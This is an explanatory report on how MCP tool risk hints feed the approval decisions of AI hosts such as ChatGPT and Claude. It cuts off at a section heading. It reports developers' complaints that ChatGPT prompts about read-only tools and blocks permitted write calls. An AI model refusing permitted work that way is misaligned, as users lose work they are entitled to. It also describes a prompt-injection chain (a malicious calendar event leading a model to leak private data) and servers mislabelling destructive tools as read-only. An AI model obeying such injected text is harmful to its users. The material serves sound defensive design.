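# How AI agent applications use MCP tool risk hints when deciding whether to ask the user

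## What tool risk hints say and where a host decides whether to ask

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software such as calendars, databases and issue trackers. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and many other companies' products, including ChatGPT and Visual Studio Code, have since adopted it. In July 2026, the protocol's lead maintainers reported that its main development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *The 2026-07-28 Specification*).

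An AI application connected to other programs can file a bug, send a message or delete a database, so its developers need a rule for when it should go ahead and when it should ask the user first. MCP lets the developer of a connected program label each action with short hints about risk, for example that the action only reads data or that it may destroy something. The application's developers decide what it does with these hints.

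### Hosts, servers and tool calls

The application the user runs is the *host*. It contains the agent, a language model that can take actions, and decides whether an action needs approval. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to a host, either from the user's machine or over the internet. A *tool* is one operation with a name, a plain-language description and a formal list of inputs. A *tool call* is a single use of a tool with particular inputs.

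MCP's documents also use the term "client" for a component inside the host that holds the connection to one server. Many of the rules apply to clients, but Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorisation decisions.

The host sends a `tools/list` request to the server and gets back the definitions of its tools, including their hints. It gives the model each tool's name, description and inputs. The model then picks a tool and writes the inputs for the call. Before sending the call to the server, the host decides whether to let it run, ask the user, or refuse it. This decision point is the *approval gate*. If the call goes ahead, the host sends a `tools/call` message, and the server carries out the operation and returns a result for the model to read.

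MCP regulates this step only loosely. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on the subject, recommends that there always be a human in the loop "with the ability to deny tool invocations". The recommendation uses SHOULD, which in technical standards marks advice that a developer may set aside for good reason, rather than MUST, which marks an obligation. The page leaves the form of user interaction open. One passage recommends confirmation prompts "for operations" and another only for "sensitive operations", so a developer could cite the page to justify a host that asks about everything or one that asks only about deletions.

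### The four hints and their defaults

A tool's definition may include an object called `annotations`, which can hold a display title and four true-or-false fields, the *risk hints*. The protocol added them in its 26 March 2025 version.

| Hint | What "true" means | Default if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates; "false" means it only adds things | true |
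| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no additional effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open world of outside entities, as a web search does; a memory tool's world is closed | true |

These definitions have been stable. Model Context Protocol's (2025) schema for the November 2025 version has the same wording and defaults as its *v2026_07_28*, a Python module generated from the newest schema. The official list of differences between the two versions, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), has no entry for tool annotations. The July version is the latest, and Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, planned to release its successor in November.

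A tool with no labels looks dangerous because the defaults for the four missing hints describe a tool that writes, may destroy what it touches, may do further damage if called twice, and may reach outside parties. A host should regard every *unannotated tool* this way, whether its server omits the `annotations` object or sends one with every hint empty. A partly filled object can mislead in the same way. If a server's author sets `readOnlyHint` to false and omits the other hints, the tool counts as destructive because `destructiveHint` defaults to true.

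`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` have meaning only when `readOnlyHint` is false. A tool marked read-only therefore counts as non-destructive when `destructiveHint` is unset, whatever that field's default.

The cautious defaults protect users only if the host's developers implement them. In the Python module, a missing hint arrives as an empty value, which the host's code must replace with the default. A programmer might instead treat every missing hint as false. That is correct for `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, but `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` default to true, so the host would wrongly treat an unannotated tool as non-destructive and unable to reach outside systems.

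### Hints from untrusted servers

All of this assumes the labels are true. The schema includes a warning that they are "not guaranteed to provide a faithful description of tool behavior". The protocol doesn't stop the author of a malicious server from marking a file-deleting tool as read-only, and an honest author can get a label wrong.

The tools page of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The previous version of the page had the same rule. The schema adds that clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on hints from untrusted servers. Neither rule includes a test for whether a server is trusted.

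*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, March 2026), a post on the MCP maintainers' blog, recounts how reviewers argued in 2025, before the hints were added, over whether clients should use annotations they can't trust. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered what a client would do with a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title, and above all the ones that describe how a tool operates. As a compromise, the final text made every annotation a hint, untrusted by default, and let each client's developers decide how much weight to give it.

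Hosmer's position is easiest to defend for `readOnlyHint`, because that hint is useful for skipping a prompt, which makes sense only if the hint is true. A malicious author gains by calling a dangerous tool safe but gains nothing by calling a safe tool dangerous, so a host could reasonably believe an untrusted server's warnings and disregard its reassurances. Under the cautious defaults, this is nearly the same as ignoring all the hints, because a host that ignores them already treats the tool as destructive. But if a host has a laxer rule for missing hints, ignoring a `destructiveHint` of true would make it less careful.

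In practice, clients seldom apply the trust rule. According to Hungerford and colleagues, most treat every installed server as trusted. Under that policy, a person who installs an unknown server also gives its author some influence over which prompts appear.

### The approval gate, step by step

Hints are one input among several. The specification sets no order of checks, and real hosts merge steps, swap them or do without some. For comparing products, though, it helps to have a generic gate in which a proposed call meets six checks in turn:

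1. **Block rules.** The user, or a configuration file, names tools that must never run. A match refuses the call.
2. **Organisation policy.** An administrator may have switched the tool off, required a prompt for it, or allowed it for everyone.
3. **Permission mode.** This setting fixes, for a whole session, how much the agent may do without asking. One mode might forbid all changes and another might run everything.
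4. **Saved approvals.** A user or administrator may have given the tool a standing permission, for one conversation, session or workspace, or for good. A button such as "always allow" in an earlier prompt is a typical origin.
5. **The hint.** The host reads the tool's annotations, fills in the defaults, and either runs the call or sends it on.
6. **The prompt.** The user sees the proposed call and approves or declines it.

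Each check either determines what happens to the call or passes it to the next check, so a hint matters only when the first four checks have all passed the call on. Suppose a tool that deletes projects has `destructiveHint` set to true. If the user has already clicked "always allow" for it, it runs at step 4 and the hint has no effect. In a run-everything mode, it runs at step 3. A harmless search tool on a block list never runs, even if its author has correctly marked it read-only.

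This makes a host's behaviour hard to interpret from outside. If a deletion goes through without a prompt, the host may have read the hint but skipped the prompt because of a saved approval or a permissive mode. Conversely, a host that never reads hints will seem to follow them if its user has saved an approval for only the search tool. A fair test needs a fresh session in the default mode, with no saved rules or approvals, and two tools that differ in a single hint.

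### Four sample tools

The examples for comparing hosts use a hypothetical project tracker whose server offers four tools. Only the company's own staff can write to the tracker, so the server's author has reason to label the tools closed-world. That label would be doubtful for a public tracker, where strangers file issues.

| Tool | What it does | Hints supplied | How it counts once the defaults are in |
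|---|---|---|---|
| `search_issues` | Finds issues that match a query | `readOnlyHint` true, `openWorldHint` false | Reads only, closed world |
| `add_comment` | Adds a comment to an issue | `readOnlyHint` false, `destructiveHint` false, `openWorldHint` false | Writes, only adds, closed world |
| `delete_project` | Deletes a project and its issues | `readOnlyHint` false, `destructiveHint` true, `openWorldHint` false | Writes, may destroy, closed world |
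| `export_report` | Reads issues and returns a summary | None | Writes, may destroy, open world |

None of them sets `idempotentHint`, so it defaults to false. That is right for `add_comment`, since a repeated call posts the comment twice. It probably overstates the risk of repeating `delete_project`, because deleting a project that is already gone has no further effect. The hint is useful for deciding whether to retry a failed call, but has little to do with whether to ask the user beforehand.

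A host that trusts the tracker's server, follows the defaults literally, and has not settled the call earlier in the gate still needs a rule for when to ask the user, because the defaults only describe tools. In examples from Hungerford and colleagues, a `readOnlyHint` of true can let a client skip the confirmation dialog, and a `destructiveHint` of true can lead it to show a warning. Together with the specification's general advice to confirm operations, these examples determine when the host asks.

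A host runs `search_issues` without a prompt and shows a prompt with a warning before running `delete_project`. `add_comment` falls in between because it changes something but destroys nothing, and the protocol doesn't firmly settle whether the host should ask. A strict host shows a prompt without the warning. A more permissive host could treat a comment as too minor to count as a "sensitive" operation and run the tool without asking.

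`export_report` only reads data, yet the literal host shows the same warning for it as for `delete_project`. On the hints alone, it even looks like the riskier of the two, because it also counts as open-world, so the host should examine its output for hostile text. The server's author left out `readOnlyHint: true`, and adding that line would fix the problem. The host has no better option, because without annotations it can't use hints to distinguish a tool that exports a report from one that wipes a disk.

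If the host does not trust the server, it ignores the hints and applies the defaults to all four tools. It then assumes that each tool writes data, may destroy data and may access external systems, so it warns the user about every one, including `search_issues`. The specification does not spell out this fallback, but it is the natural way to combine the trust rule with the defaults.

A host *over-prompts* when it asks the user about a call that its stated rule says to run without asking. For example, a host whose stated rule is to run read-only tools freely over-prompts if it asks about `search_issues`. The literal host's question about `export_report` is needless, but it isn't over-prompting because that host is following its rule. A host *under-prompts* when it runs a call without asking even though its stated rule, or the protocol's cautious default, requires approval. Running `export_report`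 without a prompt is under-prompting, even though it does no harm here. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, departs from the protocol's defaults for tools like this one.

### How hosts were using hints in March 2026

A year after the hints shipped, the maintainers said they were most commonly used to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. Hungerford and colleagues describe mostly possibilities beyond that. A company could let hints from its own internal servers drive policy and treat hints from unfamiliar servers only as information, but few products made this distinction. Hints could also feed a policy engine, a component that weighs several signals against fixed rules, such as a rule to block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. They wrote that no MCP client let users filter tools by hint or showed hints inside approval prompts, and that the closest feature in production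 was GitHub's read-only server mode, which about 17% of users had turned on. The post offers no survey to support this claim about every MCP client, though there are many and they change quickly.

The paper also reports uneven adoption. Many servers ship without any hints, and clients differ in how strictly they honour the pessimistic defaults. The paper suggests this is partly because MCP's users want different things. Developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxing, which limits the harm a program can do. Large companies want more labels than the protocol has.

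The Model Context Protocol post acknowledges that hints do nothing to help a model resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a calendar entry that the model will read. The risk of a tool that searches email, for example, also depends on what else the user has installed, which a label on that tool cannot record. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". With all three in place, an attacker who controls one piece of the content can trick the model into fetching private data and passing it on. Researchers have shown such a chain with a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The post advises client developers to use hints from untrusted servers for the interface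 and to rely on deterministic controls, such as limits on network access, for guarantees.

The post counts five existing proposals for richer labels. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April 2026 under facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI, counts six. One of the group's open questions is whether a hint should be able to change between calls. This would help with a tool that runs any database query the model writes. One query might read a table and the next delete it, but a fixed hint has to cover both, so a careful author marks the tool destructive and the user gets a prompt for every query. The group can only make recommendations, and the July specification left the four hints unchanged.

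### Four kinds of evidence

The March post describes hosts in general. Evidence about a single product comes in four kinds, which establish different things.

A company's help pages and developer guides give its stated rule for when the product should ask the user. Without that rule, there would be no standard for judging whether the product asks too often. But the documentation cannot show that the product follows the rule. Help pages can also be out of date with the current release, or fail to cover tools with no hints.

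Some companies publish their hosts' source code, which shows the order of checks and the value the program gives to a missing hint. The code is the best evidence of how the published version behaves, but it is weaker evidence for other versions. It may also leave out parts that run on the company's servers or that the company can switch on remotely.

A bug report from a product's own maintainers is useful because it shows both how they intended the program to behave and that it behaved differently as of a certain date. A later release may have fixed the bug, but a closed report does not prove that one did.

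Users' reports show what somebody saw on one machine. They are often the only evidence about closed-source products, and they can reveal behaviour that no official page mentions. But if a report leaves out the permission mode, the saved approvals or the tool's exact hints, readers can't tell which step of the host's decision produced the result. One report with the version number, the tool's definition and the steps to reproduce the problem is more useful than many comments that only agree the prompts are broken.

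## ChatGPT and its app permission levels

OpenAI has published two rules for when ChatGPT should ask the user about a tool call. The older rule applies in developer mode, a setting for people who build and test MCP servers, and depends on one risk hint, `readOnlyHint`. The newer one, from June 2026, is a set of permission levels for *apps*, OpenAI's name for connections to outside services such as Google Drive or Slack. At the default level, ChatGPT assesses the risk of each action, and OpenAI has only partly disclosed how.

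### Developer mode

Developer mode lets ChatGPT use every tool an MCP server offers, including tools that write data. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, the feature is "powerful but dangerous" and is available on the web to Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education accounts. The user switches it on in the settings and enters the address of a remote server. ChatGPT then fetches the server's tool list, and the user can turn individual tools off.

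ChatGPT respects `readOnlyHint` and treats any tool without it as a write action, which needs confirmation by default. A missing hint therefore has the same effect as `readOnlyHint: false`, the protocol's default. OpenAI does not explicitly state that read-only tools run without a prompt, but the distinction would have little purpose otherwise. The rule does not use `destructiveHint`, so a tool that deletes a project gets the same confirmation as one that posts a comment.

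A badge in each tool's details marks the tool as read or write. Each call in the conversation has a small arrow that opens its full input and output in JSON, a structured text format. OpenAI advises users to read the input before they approve a write, because a mistaken write can destroy, alter or share data. The input often matters more than the badge. For `add_comment`, it contains the exact text that ChatGPT is about to post, so a user who reads it could notice a password or a customer's address that shouldn't be there.

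The user can tell ChatGPT to remember an approval or refusal for a given tool. The saved choice applies only within that conversation, and refreshing the page clears it. It covers every call to the tool, whatever the input, so a user who saves an approval for `delete_project` also approves any later deletion while the choice is saved, whichever project the model picks. OpenAI recommends remembering approvals only for applications the user knows and trusts.

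There is good evidence that the hint affected how ChatGPT classified tools when developer mode was new. *Quick Fix* (2025), by the developer Nick Taylor, describes a server for the blogging site dev.to whose tools only fetch articles, comments and user profiles. ChatGPT listed them all as write tools until he added `readOnlyHint: true` and `openWorldHint: true` to each, and then listed them as read-only. His before and after screenshots are about 15 minutes apart, on 10 September 2025. He changed two hints at once, but OpenAI's rule mentions only `readOnlyHint`. The screenshots don't show whether the prompts also stopped.

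Under this rule, ChatGPT runs `search_issues` without asking the user, but asks before running `add_comment` or `delete_project`. It also asks before running `export_report`, because the server's author gave that tool no hints.

### The permission levels and their earlier names

In June 2026 OpenAI let users choose whether apps ask for permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes. According to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, personal users have a global setting and one for each app, and administrators of Business and Enterprise workspaces have equivalent defaults. In its *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* release notes of 8 June, OpenAI named the options "Always ask", "Any changes" and "Important actions", and said that they replaced an older setting, "Action consent".

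A fourth option, "Never ask", appears in the July 2026 text of the administrators' guide, which survives in a Malay edition, OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*. By late August the company had renamed three of the four. The descriptions in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* match the older ones closely enough to pair them:

| Label in July 2026 | Label since August 2026 | What ChatGPT does |
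|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Always ask | Asks before reading app data and before changing anything |
| Any changes | Allow read actions | Reads without asking, asks before changes |
| Important actions | Allow low-risk actions | Approves low-risk actions itself; may ask about riskier ones or refuse them |
| Never ask | Allow all actions | Runs supported actions without further prompts |

Both the name and the rule changed in the third row. In June, OpenAI promised that "Important actions" would let ChatGPT read from apps automatically, and that ChatGPT would ask before an action that might have a significant effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to reverse. OpenAI now promises automatic approval only for "low-risk" actions, and doesn't say that all reading is low-risk. If ChatGPT asks a user at this level before a search, that no longer clearly contradicts OpenAI's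 description.

"Allow low-risk actions" is also the default. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, it applies unless a setting for the account, workspace, app or individual connection overrides it.

On a personal account, the user picks a general permission level under Settings > Plugins > Permissions and can set a different level for a single connected account. Someone with two Google accounts could let ChatGPT read one freely but require it to ask before reading the other. The standard account-wide menu doesn't include "Allow all actions", so a user can turn off most prompts only for one app or connection at a time, and only where the app supports it.

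In a *managed workspace* (a Business, Enterprise or Edu account that an organisation runs for its members), administrators choose the default permission level and can set a different one for a particular app. The standard workspace-wide menu doesn't offer them "Allow all actions" either, though OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that some existing workspaces have different policies.

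Administrators have a stronger control, which OpenAI calls Actions, that limits what an app can do at all. A permission level only determines when ChatGPT asks first. For many apps, an administrator can enable the read actions, the write actions or a selection, and can choose in advance whether to enable all tools the developer adds later, only the new read actions, or none. If an administrator left the project tracker's write actions off, `add_comment` and `delete_project` would be unavailable, and no member could restore them by changing a permission level or clicking a button.

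The guide doesn't explain how ChatGPT sorts a custom server's tools into reads and writes for this purpose. If it uses `readOnlyHint`, as in developer mode, a wrong label could do more harm here than in the approval gate. With "Only enable new read actions" selected, ChatGPT would automatically enable a new tool that deletes records if its author had marked it read-only.

### Saved approvals and the missing "Always allow" button

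When ChatGPT asks for approval, it shows a card describing the app and the proposed action. The user can decline, allow the action once, or choose "Allow low-risk actions", which approves this action and later low-risk ones through the same connected account. Some personal users also get "Always allow". Both "Allow low-risk actions" and "Always allow" are much broader than the approval users can save in developer mode, which covers one tool in one conversation.

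"Always allow" addresses a long-standing complaint. In *Feature Request*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer using ChatGPT to query a database objected to having to confirm every call and asked for ChatGPT to remember approvals across conversations. Several others agreed, and one called the existing feature "a sloppy afterthought".

OpenAI withholds the button from members of managed workspaces. It also withholds it for connections that are available automatically, without the user having linked an account, and for actions that need additional safety review. OpenAI doesn't give reasons for these exclusions. The likely reason for excluding managed workspaces is that their administrators decide when ChatGPT asks for approval, and an employee's permanent approval would override a stricter choice. The account may also hold the organisation's data, so a mistake could harm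 the organisation as well as the employee.

A saved approval cannot override workspace restrictions or OpenAI's safety protections. OpenAI also excludes financial trades from saved approvals, so each trade needs its own explicit confirmation in a flow that the financial provider controls. If a scheduled or event-triggered task reaches an action that requires approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it.

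### How ChatGPT decides what is low-risk

OpenAI says that actions may need additional review if they affect another service, expose sensitive information or are difficult to undo. Its examples include sending a message or comment; creating, editing or deleting a file or record; changing security settings; and making a purchase. These cover most of what a write tool could do. OpenAI gives no examples of low-risk actions, so it is hard to name a write action that would certainly go through without a prompt.

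OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), published the month the permission levels launched, states that ChatGPT requires confirmation for external write actions. For custom MCP apps, it adds that write operations are "designed to always require explicit user confirmation". But it also describes a setting under which ChatGPT asks only before important or potentially sensitive actions, and another that allows broader use. These statements are consistent if every external write counts as important, or if the strict ones describe a default that administrators can relax, but OpenAI doesn't say which is the case.

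OpenAI's help article says only that ChatGPT decides whether to ask by evaluating actions against the app's capabilities, the provider's permissions, workspace policies and safety protections, and it doesn't mention the MCP hints. The most informative account is a forum thread, online by late June 2026, titled *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*. A developer's app had only read-only tools, and ChatGPT's copy of the metadata listed them as such, but ChatGPT still asked for confirmation on every call. Someone writing as a member of OpenAI's staff replied that read-only status "isn't an automatic exemption" and that the dialogs are "model-driven" and depend on the overall context of the conversation. This person added that OpenAI was still tuning the model, which was deliberately cautious because most ChatGPT users know little about the risks of connecting AI to other software.

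So a model acts here as an AI reviewer, and it checks for a risk that a truthful `readOnlyHint` doesn't address. According to the reply, a read tool can leak data to the server. To run `search_issues`, ChatGPT has to send the tracker a query that the model writes. If the model has just read the user's medical records and puts a diagnosis in the query, the tracker's operator receives the diagnosis, even though the search changes nothing and is correctly labeled. The problem is visible only in the conversation and the input, neither of which existed when the server's author wrote the hints.

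The hints probably still have some influence. The statement that read-only status gives no *automatic* exemption suggests that it is one of several considerations. OpenAI's *Plugins* also requires developers to provide accurate annotations so that "the model and users" can tell whether an action is safe, which implies that the model receives them. This doesn't establish that `readOnlyHint` or `destructiveHint` affects the "low-risk" judgement, and OpenAI has not disclosed a weight for them or a threshold. It is also unclear whether the model gives a hint from an unreviewed custom server as much weight as one from an app that OpenAI has checked, and whether it would judge the same call the same way twice.

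### Reports of read-only tools that still prompted

Several threads on the developer forum concern tools that ChatGPT should have recognised as safe. In *Custom Internal App (MCP Server) Started Requesting Permission*, online by early March 2026, a consultant described a client whose staff had used a custom connector without trouble since the beta. ChatGPT had recently started asking them for permission to run the connector's read-only tools. The prompts came "haphazardly", and none of the other annotations the consultant tried fully stopped them.

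In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, an undated thread, a developer reported that ChatGPT asked about every call to a tool with `readOnlyHint` set to true and both `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` set to false. ChatGPT also showed a "write" badge in the tool's details. A second user confirmed both symptoms, and a late post in *Feature Request* describes the same behavior in ChatGPT Business after what the poster believed was a recent interface change. None of the three users reports an answer from OpenAI.

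The badge helps diagnose unexpected prompts. ChatGPT may ask before using a read-only tool, and its prompts may seem haphazard, because a model weighs the whole conversation. That doesn't easily explain why ChatGPT would label the tool as a write. In the thread that drew OpenAI's explanation, ChatGPT had correctly recorded the tools as read-only but still asked, so it had evidently received the hint. If the badge reads "write", something probably went wrong earlier. ChatGPT may have disregarded the hint, kept an old copy of the tool's definition from before the author added the hint, or received it in a form it couldn't use.

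One user in the March thread fixed the problem by setting `destructiveHint` to false on the read-only tool, then deleting the server from the workspace and adding it again. Because the user made both changes, it is unclear which one worked. Adding the server again would replace an outdated copy of the tool definitions. The hint should have made no difference, because MCP gives `destructiveHint` no meaning for a read-only tool. If the hint did matter, ChatGPT was not following MCP's definitions. Setting it to false can't be a general fix, however, because the developer with the "write" badges had already done so.

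These posts are decent evidence that the problem occurred, since apparently unconnected users described the same badge and the same prompts. They don't show how common it was or whether it persists. None of the posters gave their workspace's approval setting, and under "Always ask" ChatGPT should prompt before every read. The reports of a "write" badge are the strongest evidence of over-prompting, because they conflict with OpenAI's plain statement that it respects `readOnlyHint`. A prompt at the current default level would be weaker evidence, because OpenAI no longer promises that every read at that level will run without asking the user.

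Developers can also mistake their own errors for OpenAI's. In *MCP submission still blocked* (2026), a developer complained on 23 May that OpenAI's app submission form rejected a server for missing annotations, even though a standard testing tool showed them all present. The developer thought a bug that OpenAI had marked as fixed on 17 April had returned. A follow-up post gave a solution, which was to add a few lines to the server's own code to pass the three hints along.

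### Calls that ChatGPT refuses outright

Some users had actions blocked without being asked to confirm them. *Write actions blocked on custom MCP server*, from June 2026, reports that ChatGPT Business ran the server's read tools but stopped every write before it reached the server, with a message that "OpenAI's safety checks" had blocked the call. The same server worked in Claude and Copilot. A support-style reply signed "Smith" said that confirmation depends on the app's permissions and the action's context and potential impact, and that ChatGPT may block especially risky actions instead of asking about them.

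ChatGPT has also refused calls that looked harmless to their developers. One contributor to *ChatGPT App MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks* tested for two days and found that ChatGPT always ran tools without inputs but inconsistently blocked tools with them. Another found that blocked calls went through on a second try. Both observations fit a check that examines the input and doesn't always return the same answer, though an ordinary fault in the service could also produce them.

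Behaviour in testing may not carry over to a released app. *Approved ChatGPT app's tool calls getting blocked* describes an app that OpenAI had reviewed and approved. Its developers saw no refusals in developer mode or in their company's own workspace, but refusals began once the app was open to the public. They guessed that web addresses in the tool's inputs triggered the check. Behaviour can also differ between devices. *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP* reports that in May 2026 a destructive tool brought up a confirmation window on the web and on iPhones, while on Android the call failed without reaching the server.

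### What OpenAI requires of annotations in its directory

Anyone can connect a custom server on their own responsibility, but developers must pass a review to be listed in the public directory that ChatGPT and Codex share. When submitting an app, they must explicitly set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` to true or false for every tool and justify each value in writing. OpenAI says incorrect or missing labels are a common cause of rejection, and warns that it may remove an app from the programme for misrepresentation or hidden behaviour.

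Because the submission form rejects blank hints, the protocol's defaults never apply to a listed app. For a while, the form also rejected some hints that were filled in correctly. The developer who started *MCP submission blocked* had set all three hints and justified each one, but the form still blocked the submission until OpenAI fixed the fault and apologised.

Some of OpenAI's definitions are stricter than the protocol's. A tool counts as read-only only if it has no side effects and is safe to retry. If an action sends data outside the current boundary, as an email or a file upload does, developers must present it as a write so that ChatGPT can ask for confirmation. In its guide to building MCP servers, OpenAI reserves `destructiveHint` for tools whose outcomes can be difficult or impossible to reverse.

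*Clarification needed on rejection feedback* describes a rejection from April 2026 in which OpenAI's reviewers found that one or more annotations didn't match the tools' behaviour. The developer had marked one tool as read-only although it created a temporary session on their company's own server, which many programmers would consider mere bookkeeping. The developer concluded that this tool had caused the rejection and planned to relabel it as a non-destructive write.

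In the same thread, a reply in OpenAI's voice acknowledges that `openWorldHint` isn't very well defined, then gives it an unusual interpretation, that the tool's effects are visible to someone other than the current user. By this definition, sending a Slack message would be open-world, even through Slack's own server, but updating the user's personal daily digest would not. MCP's own example of an open-world tool is web search, which might not qualify under this definition because it has no effect on anyone else.

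To get the sample tracker into the directory, its author should change `openWorldHint` on `add_comment` to true, going by the Slack example, because colleagues can read the comments it posts. `export_report` has no hints, so it would fail at the form. The author would have to add `readOnlyHint: true`, which would also end the needless prompt in developer mode.

MCP requires a host to have a basis for trusting a server's hints before relying on them. OpenAI's review provides some basis for listed apps, but OpenAI does not verify custom apps. ChatGPT still respects a custom app's `readOnlyHint` in developer mode, so the user, not OpenAI, decides to trust an unknown server's labels by connecting it.

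### The four sample tools at each level

The table assumes the tracker's original hints, a new conversation and no saved approvals. The developer mode row follows OpenAI's documented rule, and the other rows follow the descriptions of the four levels.

| Setting | `search_issues` | `add_comment` | `delete_project` | `export_report` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer mode | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
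| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Runs | Asks | Asks | Probably asks |
| Allow low-risk actions (default) | Probably runs | Probably asks | Asks or refuses | Unclear |
| Allow all actions | Runs | Runs | Runs, unless a safety check refuses | Runs |

At "Allow read actions", whether ChatGPT asks the user before running `export_report` depends on how it identifies read actions. If it follows the developer mode rule, it treats `export_report` as a write because the tool has no annotations, and it prompts the user. If a model judges the tool by its name and description, it might correctly classify the tool as read-only, and ChatGPT wouldn't need to ask.

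The default row is the least certain. `search_issues` carries very little risk, but ChatGPT might still ask if the query contained something private. OpenAI lists comments among the actions that can require review, so ChatGPT would probably ask about `add_comment`, and the whitepaper's promise about custom apps would make that certain. Deletion is also on the list and is hard to undo, so ChatGPT should at least ask about `delete_project`. A reviewer that relied on MCP's defaults would treat `export_report` as potentially destructive and able to reach the outside world, while one that relied on the description would think it only summarizes some issues.

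A developer could test whether ChatGPT uses `readOnlyHint` by offering it two copies of `export_report` that differ only in that hint, then having it call each one many times at the default level with the same input. Repeated calls are needed because a model that weighs context may not make the same decision every time. If ChatGPT asked the user about the copy without the hint much more often, the hint would be affecting its judgement of risk.

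## Connectors in the Claude apps

The Claude apps rely more on settings than ChatGPT, whose default level leaves much of the decision to a model. The apps use risk hints to sort a server's tools into groups, and the user or an administrator chooses how Claude treats each group. Anthropic calls an MCP server attached to Claude a *connector*. The same connector settings apply to Claude on the web, on the desktop and on phones, and to Claude Cowork, an agent for longer tasks that runs in Anthropic's cloud or in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, adds its own permission rules.

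### Tool categories and their settings

On Team and Enterprise plans, owners see a connector's tools grouped by type in its Tools tab. Anthropic's guide to connectors gives read-only tools and write/delete tools as examples of these groups. Owners can set a whole group or a single tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked".

Individual users have a similar page. Hartherz (2026), in *Claude*, explains to fellow developers how to make a connector read-only by setting its write/delete group to "Blocked", and mentions that there may be groups besides the usual two. Rentman, whose connector has 55 tools, describes the same three choices for each tool: Claude uses it automatically, asks first, or can't use it.

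The groups evidently come from the hints. When a developer submits a server to Anthropic's public directory, the submission portal lists the tools by whether their annotations declare them read-only or write, according to Anthropic's instructions. In *MCP plugin*, a feature request for a content management system, jhb-dev reports that claude.ai also groups tools by their hints, and that it treated all of the system's unannotated tools alike.

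Anthropic doesn't document which group on the settings page an unannotated tool goes in. The write/delete group is the most likely, because such a tool counts as a destructive write under the protocol's defaults and Cowork treats it as a write. But Claude could put it in one of the other groups that Hartherz mentions.

How the apps group unannotated tools matters to an administrator who follows Anthropic's training course, which teaches that blocking a connector's write and delete tools makes it read-only. If `export_report` is in the write/delete group, members lose a harmless tool when that group is blocked. If unannotated tools have their own group, a deletion tool without hints could stay available after the administrator blocks the write/delete group. The safe approach is to check each tool individually.

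### What Claude does before anyone changes a setting

For connector developers, Anthropic's review criteria describe the effect of the hints in careful terms. Claude "can" take them into account when it chooses whether to prompt. A read-only tool "can run without per-call confirmation", while a destructive one may need it. Three things can affect the outcome:

- the user's own settings, such as a saved "Always allow" for one tool
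- the organisation's settings, which may demand approval or block the tool
- the permission setting of the conversation, such as "Manually approve" or "Automatically approve" in Cowork

This wording makes it hard to show that Claude asks too often before running read-only tools, or too rarely before running destructive ones. If Claude asks before running `search_issues`, for example, that doesn't contradict Anthropic, which said only that a read-only tool *can* run without asking. A firmer rule would name the default setting for each group, but Anthropic's guide to connectors doesn't give those defaults.

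The defaults are clearest for some of Anthropic's Google connectors. *Claude can now send Gmail emails*, from Tom's Guide, reports that Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, and before it shares, moves or trashes a file in Google Drive. On Team and Enterprise plans, owners decide whether members may skip those prompts. The article's feature list doesn't mention approval for uploading a file, creating a folder or deleting a calendar event. That may only be an omission, but Claude may not ask before every write.

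Third-party accounts disagree about whether Claude asks permission before using read-only tools. Audiense's *Why am I constantly asked to grant permission*, a help page with a screenshot from July 2025, told customers that Claude asked by default each time it tried to open their report data, and that they could stop this by choosing "Always allow". Ryze AI, which makes a connector for advertising campaigns, tells its customers to leave read-only tools on automatic, where "they just run". TechWolf's *Wiring up connectors*, part of a company course on Cowork, advises users to set read-only tools to "Always allow" so that Claude can work without interrupting them, which suggests that Claude asks before using at least some of these tools by default.

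Audiense and Ryze could both be right, because Audiense's tools may have lacked `readOnlyHint` in 2025, or Anthropic may have changed the default since. Neither company publishes the tools' annotations alongside its advice, so readers can't check either explanation. Spendesk tells users in *Chapter 3* that approval on claude.ai and Claude Desktop generally happens once for the whole connector, not for each tool. Anthropic's documentation of per-tool settings contradicts this. Spendesk may have confused connecting an account, which a user does once, with approving a call.

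There is no good evidence that Claude restricts tools with `destructiveHint` more than other write tools. The usual settings page puts writing and deleting in one group, and the extra check in Cowork applies to all write-capable tools. jhb-dev argues for adding the hint to a deletion tool because hosts could then require stronger confirmation, but this isn't an observation of how Claude behaves. The Google defaults aren't evidence of it either, because Claude also asks before sending an email, which destroys nothing.

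A user who wants Claude to post comments without asking but ask before deleting projects therefore needs to set those two tools individually. Choosing "Always allow" for the whole write/delete group would let Claude do both without asking.

### Organisation policy, custom roles and the member's own choice

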